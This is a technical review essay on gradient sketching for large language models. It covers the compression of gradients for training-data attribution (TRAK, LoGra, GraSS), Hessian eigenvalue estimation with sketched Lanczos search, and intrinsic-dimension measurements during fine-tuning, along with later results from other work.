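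QK is the fastest of the three even at equal accuracy, since its time hardly depends on $D$. It reaches 0.99 at $D = 2^{17}$ in 91 ms. But its sketches are then 16 times as long as AFFD's, so a million of them take 512 GiB instead of 32 GiB.

*TRAK* reports better speeds for its own program, with up to 80,000 dimensions adding little to the runtime. That runtime includes computing the gradients, and the program can reuse its random numbers across a batch of examples, so part of the difference may come from the set-up. The program is also hard to replace. Schioppa could not write a competitive version in JAX, and his version in Triton, another language for GPU programs, took 879 ms at $2^{12}$ and 12,900 ms at $2^{15}$. Storing the dense matrix in pieces was slower still, taking about 4 seconds at $D = 2^{12}$ to project the gradient of GPT-2's token embeddings alone.

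### LoGra and the structure of a layer's gradient

TRAK and Schioppa's explicit sketches both start from the full gradient. Choe, Ahn and colleagues (2024), in *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?*, avoid forming it. Their method, LoGra, uses the fact that most of a network's parameters sit in linear layers, which multiply an input by a weight matrix. Let $a_t$ be the layer's input at position $t$ in the text, and let $b_t$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output there. The gradient of the weights, written as one long vector, is

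$$g = \sum_t a_t \otimes b_t .$$

LoGra chooses a projection with the same structure, $P_a \otimes P_b$. The projection then acts on each part separately:

$$(P_a \otimes P_b)\, g = \sum_t (P_a a_t) \otimes (P_b b_t).$$

If a layer has a $4{,}096 \times 4{,}096$ weight matrix and its inputs and output gradients are projected to 64 numbers each, the compressed gradient has $64 \times 64 = 4{,}096$ numbers. The two small projection matrices have about 524,000 entries in total, while a dense projection of the same gradient would need 69 billion. Each position in the text takes about 528,000 multiplications, compared with 16.8 million just to form the full gradient.

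Schioppa's paper neither cites nor tests LoGra, but LoGra has a lot in common with its sketches. For a single layer, $P_a \otimes P_b$ has the same form as QK with two factors. LoGra also works as an implicit sketch. Choe and colleagues add a small bottleneck with zero weights to each layer, which leaves the network's output unchanged, and differentiate with respect to those weights. Unlike Schioppa's implicit mode, LoGra does not need to expand the $D$ variables into a change to all $N$ parameters.

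QK flattens the whole gradient and reshapes it into a cube, ignoring layer boundaries. It therefore needs the full gradient and cannot work on $a_t$ and $b_t$ separately. But it handles any kind of parameter and gives one vector for the whole network, whereas LoGra gives one for each linear layer.

LoGra's structure reduces its accuracy. Like QK, it is least accurate on inputs that are Kronecker products, such as the gradient from a single position, $a_t \otimes b_t$. With 64 rows in each Gaussian factor, the squared length of this gradient's sketch has a standard deviation of about 25% of the true value, compared with 2.2% for a dense projection to 4,096 numbers. Summing over many positions and layers should reduce this error.

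Choe and colleagues measured LoGra's LDS on two image classifiers and on GPT-2 with WikiText. LoGra scored slightly below EKFAC, a much slower influence function with a factored curvature matrix, and clearly above the plain gradient dot product. It also beat TRAK on the image tasks, but each method could use only one trained model, and TRAK normally improves a lot when averaged over several.

On Llama3-8B-Instruct and a billion tokens of web text, LoGra compared about 79,000 pairs of examples per second on one A100 GPU, against 12 for EKFAC. Most of that 6,500-fold difference arises because LoGra stored the compressed training gradients, which took 3.5 TB, while EKFAC had to recompute the training gradients for every batch of queries. Any sketch small enough to store would give much of the same speedup.

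### Dot products as a yardstick

The plain dot product, which Schioppa's sketches aim to reproduce, was one of the weaker methods in LoGra's tests. Schioppa gives several reasons for using it anyway. It is simple, which makes it practical to compare many algorithms and layers. An LDS test would require at least 50 models fine-tuned on different subsets and would add more settings to tune. He also cites his 2023 work, which found that over a limited number of fine-tuning steps, dot products track changes in the loss and help select examples for correcting a model's errors. Finally, he points out that TRAK also relies on sketches that preserve dot products.

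The last reason is true but incomplete. *TRAK* argues that if gradients stay fixed during training, the model's outputs depend on them only through their dot products, so a sketch that preserves these also preserves the course of training. But TRAK's score also includes an inverse matrix, $(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}$. In *TRAK*'s experiments, removing it lowered the LDS from 0.499 to 0.056 on a task of telling cats from dogs. Nearly all of the method's accuracy on that task thus depends on a step that Schioppa's attribution test leaves out.

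A sketch can preserve the lengths of gradients and still badly distort the influence score computed from them. Suppose the curvature matrix is diagonal with entries 100 and 1, and both gradients are $(0, 1)$, so the influence score is 1. A sketch that adds the two coordinates together maps each gradient to the number 1, which preserves its length. But it also mixes the low-curvature direction with the high-curvature one, so the curvature matrix becomes $100 + 1 = 101$ and the score falls to $1/101$.

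*A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions* works out how long a sketch must be to avoid this. Without regularisation, it preserves all the scores only if $D$ is at least the rank of the curvature matrix, the number of its non-zero eigenvalues. In a large network, the rank is often close to the number of training examples. Regularisation, which adds $\lambda$ times the identity before inverting, replaces the rank with the effective dimension

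$$d_\lambda = \sum_j \frac{h_j}{h_j + \lambda},$$

where the $h_j$ are the eigenvalues. Directions with curvature far above $\lambda$ count as nearly one each, and those far below it count for very little. For example, take eigenvalues of 100, 10 and 1, plus a thousand of 0.01, with $\lambda = 1$. The rank is 1,003, but the effective dimension is $0.99 + 0.91 + 0.5 + 9.9$, or about 12.

It is sufficient for $D$ to be of order $(d_\lambda + \log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the error and $\delta$ is the probability of failure. In this example, $d_\lambda/\varepsilon^2$ is about 1,230 at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, so the saving disappears when the scores must be accurate. The saving matters much more when the rank is in the millions. The theorem also assumes a sketch with independent rows, which AFFD and QK do not have. A separate result covers sketches like LoGra's, provided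 that the curvature matrix is a Kronecker product. Each factor then needs a length of order $1/\varepsilon^2$, so the total grows as $1/\varepsilon^4$.

However, matching the exact influence function more closely does not necessarily predict retraining better. TRAK used $D = 4{,}000$ on a language task with 50,000 training examples, which is probably far below the rank, and added no explicit regularisation. It still reached an LDS of 0.416 with ten models. On the cats-and-dogs task, its LDS rose with $D$ and then fell, and the paper suggests that a small $D$ may act as a regulariser.

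The curvature matrix also limits the benefit of a very long sketch. Its sketched version has $D^2$ entries, which take up 256 MiB at $D = 2^{13}$ but 256 GiB at $D = 2^{18}$, a length at which AFFD is much faster than TRAK's projection. Layerwise methods avoid this problem by giving each layer its own small matrix, but they ignore interactions between layers. GPT-2 small has 48 weight matrices in its twelve blocks. At 4,096 numbers for each, one example's sketch has about 197,000 numbers. The 48 curvature matrices need only 3 GiB, while a single matrix for the whole sketch would need 144 GiB.

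### Later tests against retraining

*GraSS* does not measure the LDS of AFFD, AFJL or QK, but its results suggest that the exact type of random projection matters little. On a small network that classifies handwritten digits, at $D = 8{,}192$, a Gaussian projection scored 0.4346 and a projection labelled a fast transform scored 0.4347. That label is doubtful, so a sparse projection in the same test is better evidence. It scored 0.4357, and it adds each gradient entry, with a random sign, to a single output number.

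Even keeping random coordinates of the gradient and discarding the rest sometimes works. For GPT-2 small, *GraSS* compares this with LoGra at several lengths per layer:

| Numbers per layer | Random coordinates | LoGra |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.103 | 0.119 |
| 1,024 | 0.148 | 0.182 |
| 4,096 | 0.239 | 0.234 |

Unlike selecting a single layer, sampling random coordinates from every linear layer lets every layer contribute to the score. But random coordinates are not a safe replacement for a sketch. On the music model, at $D = 8{,}192$, they scored 0.147, against 0.401 for the best projection. A few coordinates can miss most of a gradient whose mass is unevenly spread, a problem that the pre-conditioner in AFFD and AFJL prevents.

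For linear layers, compression is no longer the slowest step. *GraSS* combines coordinate selection with sparse projection and compresses gradients of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct about 2.7 times as fast as LoGra. Computing and saving the gradients is only about 17% faster overall, because the forward and backward passes take most of the time. Heo and colleagues' one-bit projection (2026) instead reduces storage. It uses one bit per number, so 4,096 numbers take up 512 bytes.

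The choice of gradient may now matter more than the choice of sketch. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter language model on invented facts, so they knew which documents the model had learned each fact from. In one test with 50 documents per fact and many distracting documents, the plain gradient dot product found 1% of the right documents, and a sketch that preserved dot products exactly would have done the same.

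Yu and colleagues trace much of the problem to the usual training loss, $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct next token. Its gradient contains a factor of $1 - p$, so tokens the model has learned well contribute almost nothing, even when they contain the fact in question. Replacing the loss with $-\log[p/(1-p)]$ removes the factor. With this loss and only the ten highest-scoring tokens of each document counted, the dot product found all the right documents.

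The change of loss also helped on an existing set of real facts. Yu and colleagues removed the documents that TRAK ranked highest and retrained the model. Its accuracy on the facts fell by 40% when TRAK used the new loss and by 8% when it used the old one, so the new loss helped TRAK find more of the documents that mattered. TRAK's own experiments gave the opposite result. On the cats-and-dogs task, including the factor of $1 - p$ raised the LDS from 0.391 to 0.499. The LDS tests predictions about random halves of the training set, while Yu and colleagues test whether a method finds the few documents behind one fact, so the best gradient may depend on which of these the user needs.

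## What the sketches showed about the loss landscape

Schioppa also checked whether findings about the loss surfaces of smaller networks hold for pre-trained language models, using the sketches to estimate Hessian eigenvalues and measure intrinsic dimension.

### Finding eigenvalues from Hessian-vector products

An eigenvector $u_i$ of the Hessian $H$ is a direction that $H$ only rescales, meaning $H u_i = \lambda_i u_i$. The eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ is the curvature of the loss in that direction. It is large when the loss curves sharply upward and negative when the loss curves downward.

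Any starting vector is a mixture of eigenvectors, $v = \sum_i c_i u_i$. Applying $H$ to it $k$ times gives

$$H^k v = \sum_i c_i \lambda_i^k u_i ,$$

so repeated HVPs magnify the directions with the largest eigenvalues, whether positive or negative. The space spanned by $v, Hv, \dots, H^{m-1}v$ is called a Krylov subspace, and it soon contains good approximations to those directions.

The Arnoldi iteration produces unit vectors $q_1, \dots, q_m$ that span this subspace, making each new vector perpendicular to all the earlier ones. If $Q$ is the matrix with these vectors as columns, then the $m \times m$ matrix $T = Q^\top H Q$ is small enough for standard software to find its eigenvalues and eigenvectors. The eigenvalues of $T$ approximate the extreme eigenvalues of $H$. If $w$ is an eigenvector of $T$, then $Qw$ approximates an eigenvector of $H$.

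*Hessian Surgery* (2026) points out that the eigenvalue estimates all converge together, at a rate that depends on the gaps between eigenvalues. The number of steps is therefore not the number of eigenvalues found, and ten steps can be enough for nine outliers if the gaps are large.

Because $H$ is symmetric, each step would need only the last two vectors if arithmetic were exact. This shortcut is called the Lanczos recurrence. With rounding errors, the vectors gradually stop being perpendicular, and the same eigenvalue appears again as if it were new. Granziol (2025), in *HessFormer*, saw several of these repeats, or "ghosts", within 25 steps on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, found that the shortcut lost accuracy at around 100 steps, whatever the numerical precision.

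To avoid storing every full-length vector, Schioppa runs the whole search in $D$ dimensions, on the operator

$$v \mapsto \Phi\, H\, \Phi^\top v .$$

Each step lifts a vector of length $D$ to the full parameter space with $\Phi^\top$, computes an ordinary HVP there, and compresses the result with $\Phi$. Only the short vectors stay in memory. At $D = 2^{20}$, a thousand steps on GPT-2 Large (770 million parameters) need about 4 GB of storage instead of about 3 TB. On the smaller GPT-2, one sketched HVP with AFFD took 397 ms on a V100 GPU, or 111 ms with the FFT as pre-conditioner.

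### Which eigenvalues a sketch preserves

Writing $H$ in terms of its eigenvectors shows why this can work:

$$\Phi H \Phi^\top = \sum_i \lambda_i\, (\Phi u_i)(\Phi u_i)^\top .$$

The sketched eigenvectors $\Phi u_i$ have lengths close to 1 and are nearly perpendicular. If a few eigenvalues are much larger than the rest, sketching barely changes their terms. But $N$ vectors cannot all be perpendicular in $D$ dimensions, so the many small terms overlap and add up to noise.

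Swartworth and Woodruff (2023) proved in *Optimal Eigenvalue Approximation via Sketching* that a Gaussian sketch with $D$ of order $1/\varepsilon^2$ estimates every eigenvalue, with its sign, to within $\varepsilon \|H\|_F$, where $\|H\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared eigenvalues. Suppose $H$ has ten eigenvalues of 1 and a hundred million small ones, half of them $+0.001$ and half $-0.001$. Then $\|H\|_F$ is about 10.5. If the theorem's unspecified constant is 1, the error bound is 0.33 at $D = 2^{10}$ and 0.01 at $D = 2^{20}$. The longer sketch estimates the ten large eigenvalues to within about 1% but cannot distinguish the small ones from zero.

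A sketch also shifts all the eigenvalues by about $\mathrm{Tr}(H)/D$, where the trace $\mathrm{Tr}(H)$ is the sum of the eigenvalues of $H$, and Swartworth and Woodruff's theorem requires subtracting this shift. In the example, the small eigenvalues cancel, so the shift is tiny. If they were all $+0.001$, the trace would be about 100,000 and the shift about 0.1, even at $D = 2^{20}$. Negative eigenvalues would then look less negative than they are. Schioppa cites the theorem but does not describe this correction. The proof also depends on the sketch being Gaussian, and Swartworth and Woodruff leave open whether the result holds for other common sketches.

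The evidence for AFFD, AFJL and QK is therefore empirical. On GPT-2, the smallest $D$ that brought the average error on the ten largest eigenvalues below 5% was $2^{10}$ for AFFD, $2^{12}$ for AFJL and $2^{13}$ for QK. Using only the best single layer gave an error of 19%. If Schioppa compared the eigenvalues without first fitting an offset, the shift in this test must have been small even at $D = 2^{10}$, and it would be about a thousand times smaller at $2^{20}$.

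The number of steps also limits accuracy. Swartworth and Woodruff proved that no method using fewer than about $1/\varepsilon^2$ matrix-vector products can guarantee an error of at most $\varepsilon \|H\|_F$ on every matrix. A thousand HVPs therefore can't guarantee an error below about 3% of $\|H\|_F$. The search is much more accurate when large gaps separate the top eigenvalues, so it suits outliers better than the closely spaced eigenvalues in the middle of the spectrum.

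### The spectrum during fine-tuning

Schioppa used AFFD with $D = 2^{20}$ and a thousand-dimensional Krylov subspace to follow three models during fine-tuning. He fine-tuned RoBERTa and GPT-2 Large on SNLI, a three-class task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. He fine-tuned BART on XSUM, a task of summarizing news articles in one sentence. He trained all three with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), a batch size of 32 and a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, and estimated the spectrum eight times in the first 500 steps and then every thousand steps.

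The experiment tests two observations from smaller networks. One is that negative eigenvalues gradually disappear during training. The other is that a classifier with $K$ classes develops $K-1$ outlier eigenvalues, and the gradient comes to lie mostly in the space spanned by their eigenvectors. One would expect $K-1$ rather than $K$ because adding the same amount to all $K$ class scores leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged. Earlier work had also attributed the outliers to training without normalisation layers.

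To track negative eigenvalues, Schioppa divided the absolute value of the most negative eigenvalue by the most positive one. This ratio fell during training in GPT-2 Large and BART but stayed relatively high in RoBERTa. RoBERTa also had six outlier eigenvalues, while the rule predicts two. The gradient's alignment with the outlier space was 27% for RoBERTa, 35% for GPT-2 Large and 8% for BART, lower than in the earlier studies. All three models had outliers even though they use layer normalisation.

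The main text's cautious wording, that the observations don't fully carry over, is better than one caption's claim that these results "disprove" the conjectures. A single counterexample does refute a universal rule, but two of the three models fit the observation about negative eigenvalues. RoBERTa may also have been far from a minimum, since plain SGD moves the parameters slowly at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$.

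The count of six depends on Schioppa's definition of an outlier as any eigenvalue above 20% of the largest. He chose this threshold by looking at a figure in an earlier paper, and a higher one could give a smaller count. BART doesn't test the rule because it predicts each next token from a vocabulary of about 50,000. The rule would therefore predict about 50,000 outliers, far more than a thousand-step search can separate.

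The alignment figures are low compared with earlier work but high compared with chance. If they measure the share of the gradient's squared length that lies in the subspace, a random direction in the sketched space would have a share of about 0.0006% in a six-dimensional subspace, so RoBERTa's 27% is a strong alignment. The evidence that outliers don't depend on missing normalisation layers is firmer, because one model with both normalisation and outliers is enough to show it.

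### Later measurements of large Hessians

Whether negative eigenvalues appear can depend on how much data is used to compute the Hessian. The Hessian of a sample is the true average plus sampling noise, which pushes eigenvalues outward in both directions. Granziol studied Pythia-12B, an open model trained on a public text collection called the Pile, and found that the negative eigenvalues disappeared when he used a larger sample of the Pile. On Wikipedia text, they shrank but remained. He attributes this to the model not having trained on Wikipedia, but that explanation is doubtful because the Pile includes English Wikipedia.

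Schioppa lists the training batch size but no separate sample size for the Hessian, so some of RoBERTa's negative curvature could be sampling noise.

Much larger models also show negative eigenvalues. For a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, Granziol reports eigenvalues ranging from about $-82{,}000$ to about $21{,}000$. *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (Granziol and Juarev, 2026) also reports very large negative eigenvalues in OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter open model. These measurements are rough because both searches took only ten steps and did not keep the vectors perpendicular.

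Granziol and Juarev call the 120-billion-parameter result "only indicative", partly because they do not know what data OpenAI trained the model on. They also lacked the resources to repeat the measurement with more data. On the much smaller Pythia-160M, they found that using 30 times more data barely changed the spectrum. This is hard to reconcile with the result for Pythia-12B, though the two experiments differ in model size, in how they compute HVPs and in whether they keep the vectors perpendicular.

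Meterez and colleagues provide the best evidence. They trained a 150-million-parameter transformer from scratch and ran 1,200 Lanczos steps at several points in training, storing every vector in full, which took about 750 GB across 16 H100 GPUs. Increasing the sample from 10 million to 100 million tokens did not significantly change the spectrum, and the Hessian still had negative eigenvalues at the end of training. This supports Schioppa's doubts that they disappear, although the model was in pre-training, not fine-tuning. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *WinQ*, also found negative eigenvalues throughout 80,000 steps of training a Llama model with weights rounded to a few bits, a setting further from ordinary fine-tuning.

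The same study by Meterez and colleagues is more favorable to the rule about classes. In next-token prediction, each token in the vocabulary is a class. At small and medium batch sizes, the spectrum had a distinct group of large eigenvalues, about as many as the 8,192 tokens in the vocabulary. The group was no longer distinct at the largest batch size. Meterez and colleagues identified the group from a bend in the spectrum rather than a cutoff at a fixed share of the largest eigenvalue, so a 20% threshold could have missed most of it.

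Schioppa also used a quadratic approximation to estimate how much loss training could still remove along each eigenvector of the Hessian. For the $i$-th eigenvector $u_i$, with eigenvalue $\lambda_i$, this amount is proportional to $\langle u_i, g \rangle^2 / \lambda_i$, where $g$ is the gradient. It fell so slowly with $i$ that most of the removable loss lay far down the spectrum. A few high-curvature directions can therefore contain a large share of the gradient but account for little of the removable loss.

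A sketch could not have replaced the full vectors in this study. With 1,200 steps, the search resolves eigenvalues about 1.4 million times smaller than the largest. By Swartworth and Woodruff's bound, with its constant again taken as 1, a sketch with $D = 2^{20}$ is only accurate to about a thousandth of $\|H\|_F$, and $\|H\|_F$ is at least as large as the top eigenvalue. Schioppa's method can track outlier eigenvalues with few computing resources, but the small ones require full-length vectors or a much longer sketch.

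### Searching for the intrinsic dimension in one run

The usual search for the intrinsic dimension trains a new vector $\omega$ of $D$ adjustable numbers for each candidate $D$. Schioppa says a binary search takes $\log_2(N/D_{\min})$ runs, where $D_{\min}$ is the smallest candidate, but that is how many runs it takes to try every power of two. From $2^{10}$ to $2^{27}$, the formula gives 17 runs, while a true binary search over the exponents would need four or five.

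His own search takes a single run:

1. Draw one map for the largest allowed dimension, and update only the first $d$ coordinates of $\omega$.
2. Train for a fixed number of steps, then evaluate the model.
3. If the score has reached the target, return $d$.
4. If the score has improved by less than a set amount, double $d$. Continue training from the current parameters.

The model stays in the subspace given by the first $d$ coordinates, so reaching the target shows that $d$ random directions are enough. A further run at half that dimension checks whether fewer are enough. On XSUM, the search evaluated the model every 2,000 steps and doubled $d$ when the score rose by less than 0.5 points. The search took 40,000 steps, twice as many as full fine-tuning. On SNLI, it took as many steps as full fine-tuning.

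Schioppa ran each search with three random seeds and three maps, and set the target at 90% of the fully fine-tuned model's score:

| Task and metric | Target | Fastfood | AFJL | QK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, accuracy | 80.1% | $2^{13}$ to $2^{14}$ | $2^{13}$ to $2^{14}$ | $2^{13}$ |
| XSUM, Rouge-1 | 36.6 | $2^{25}$ to $2^{26}$ | $2^{24}$ to $2^{25}$ | $2^{25}$ to $2^{26}$ |

Rouge-1 measures how many words a summary shares with a reference summary, and Rouge-2 does the same for pairs of adjacent words. Schioppa's overall estimates for Rouge-1 are $2^{24}$ with AFJL and $2^{25}$ with the other two maps. The estimate for Rouge-2 is the full model dimension, about $2^{27}$. A run at $2^{26}$ reached 14.4, below the target of 15.69.

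The SNLI result agrees with earlier work on classification. An earlier study of generative fine-tuning could not have found the XSUM result, because it used Fastfood and lacked the memory to go beyond 500,000 dimensions. Fastfood gives nearly the same result here as the new maps, so the high dimension is not an artifact of AFJL or QK.

Schioppa describes the XSUM values as close to the full model dimension. They are close on the search's doubling scale, but $2^{25}$ is only a quarter of the model's parameters and $2^{24}$ an eighth. The Rouge-2 result also depends heavily on the 90% target. A target of 15.69 implies a full score of about 17.4, so the run at $2^{26}$ reached 83% of the full score. With an 80% target, the intrinsic dimension would be at most $2^{26}$, half the model's parameters.

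Failing to reach a target also doesn't prove that the subspace contains no good solution. *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2026) makes this point about all such measurements, which depend on the optimiser and settings like the learning rate. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) avoids random projections of all the parameters because they can be hard to optimise in larger models. It uses LoRA instead, which trains a small low-rank change to each weight matrix. Schioppa's experiment shows that one model on one generative task needed a very large random subspace under his training settings, but it doesn't give a general figure for language models.

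### Generalisation bounds and very small updates

Intrinsic dimension matters for theories of why large networks work well on new data. Some generalisation bounds limit the gap between training and test error to roughly $\sqrt{D/n}$, where $D$ is the intrinsic dimension and $n$ is the number of training examples. For SNLI, with $D = 2^{13}$ and about 550,000 training examples, this is about 0.12. For XSUM, with $D = 2^{25}$ and about 204,000 examples, it is about 13. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so a bound of that size gives no information.

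This rules out the simple argument that fine-tuning generalises because its intrinsic dimension is always small. Useful generalisation bounds for generative models are still possible, and *From Low Intrinsic Dimensionality to Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds in Deep Multi-Task Learning* (2025) cites some. A bound can use a smaller $D$ than the one needed to reach 90% of full performance and still give a meaningful guarantee, despite the higher training error.

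Some recent results look like the opposite of Schioppa's. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) introduces TinyLoRA, whose updates often take up less than 1 KB and come close to the performance of full fine-tuning. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses the same method to derive bounds and gives its formula. TinyLoRA factors each pre-trained weight matrix as $W_0 \approx U \Sigma V^\top$, keeping only its strongest directions, and changes it by

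$$\Delta W = U \Sigma \Big( \sum_i v_i P_i \Big) V^\top .$$

The $P_i$ are small fixed random matrices, and only the numbers $v_i$ are trainable.

The two findings are compatible. TinyLoRA's results come from reinforcement learning on large models, and *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* reports that the method works less well on smaller models or without reinforcement learning. The BART experiment used a small model on a supervised task, XSUM. Reinforcement learning may also need less new information if it mostly strengthens abilities the model already has, whereas a high Rouge-2 score requires matching the wording of particular reference summaries.

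The subspaces differ too. A random $D$-dimensional subspace contains on average only a fraction $D/N$ of the squared length of any particular update, so one with $2^{13}$ dimensions misses almost all of the update. TinyLoRA instead works within directions that are already prominent in the pre-trained weights. *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* found a similar advantage in small networks, where fine-tuning a well-chosen sparse set of weights often reached a low loss with fewer parameters than training in a random subspace.

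Schioppa suggests that generative tasks may need non-linear projections to reveal a much lower intrinsic dimension. But TinyLoRA's update $\Delta W$ is linear in the $v_i$, so TinyLoRA shows that a linear subspace built from the pre-trained weights can be enough, at least for reinforcement learning on large models.
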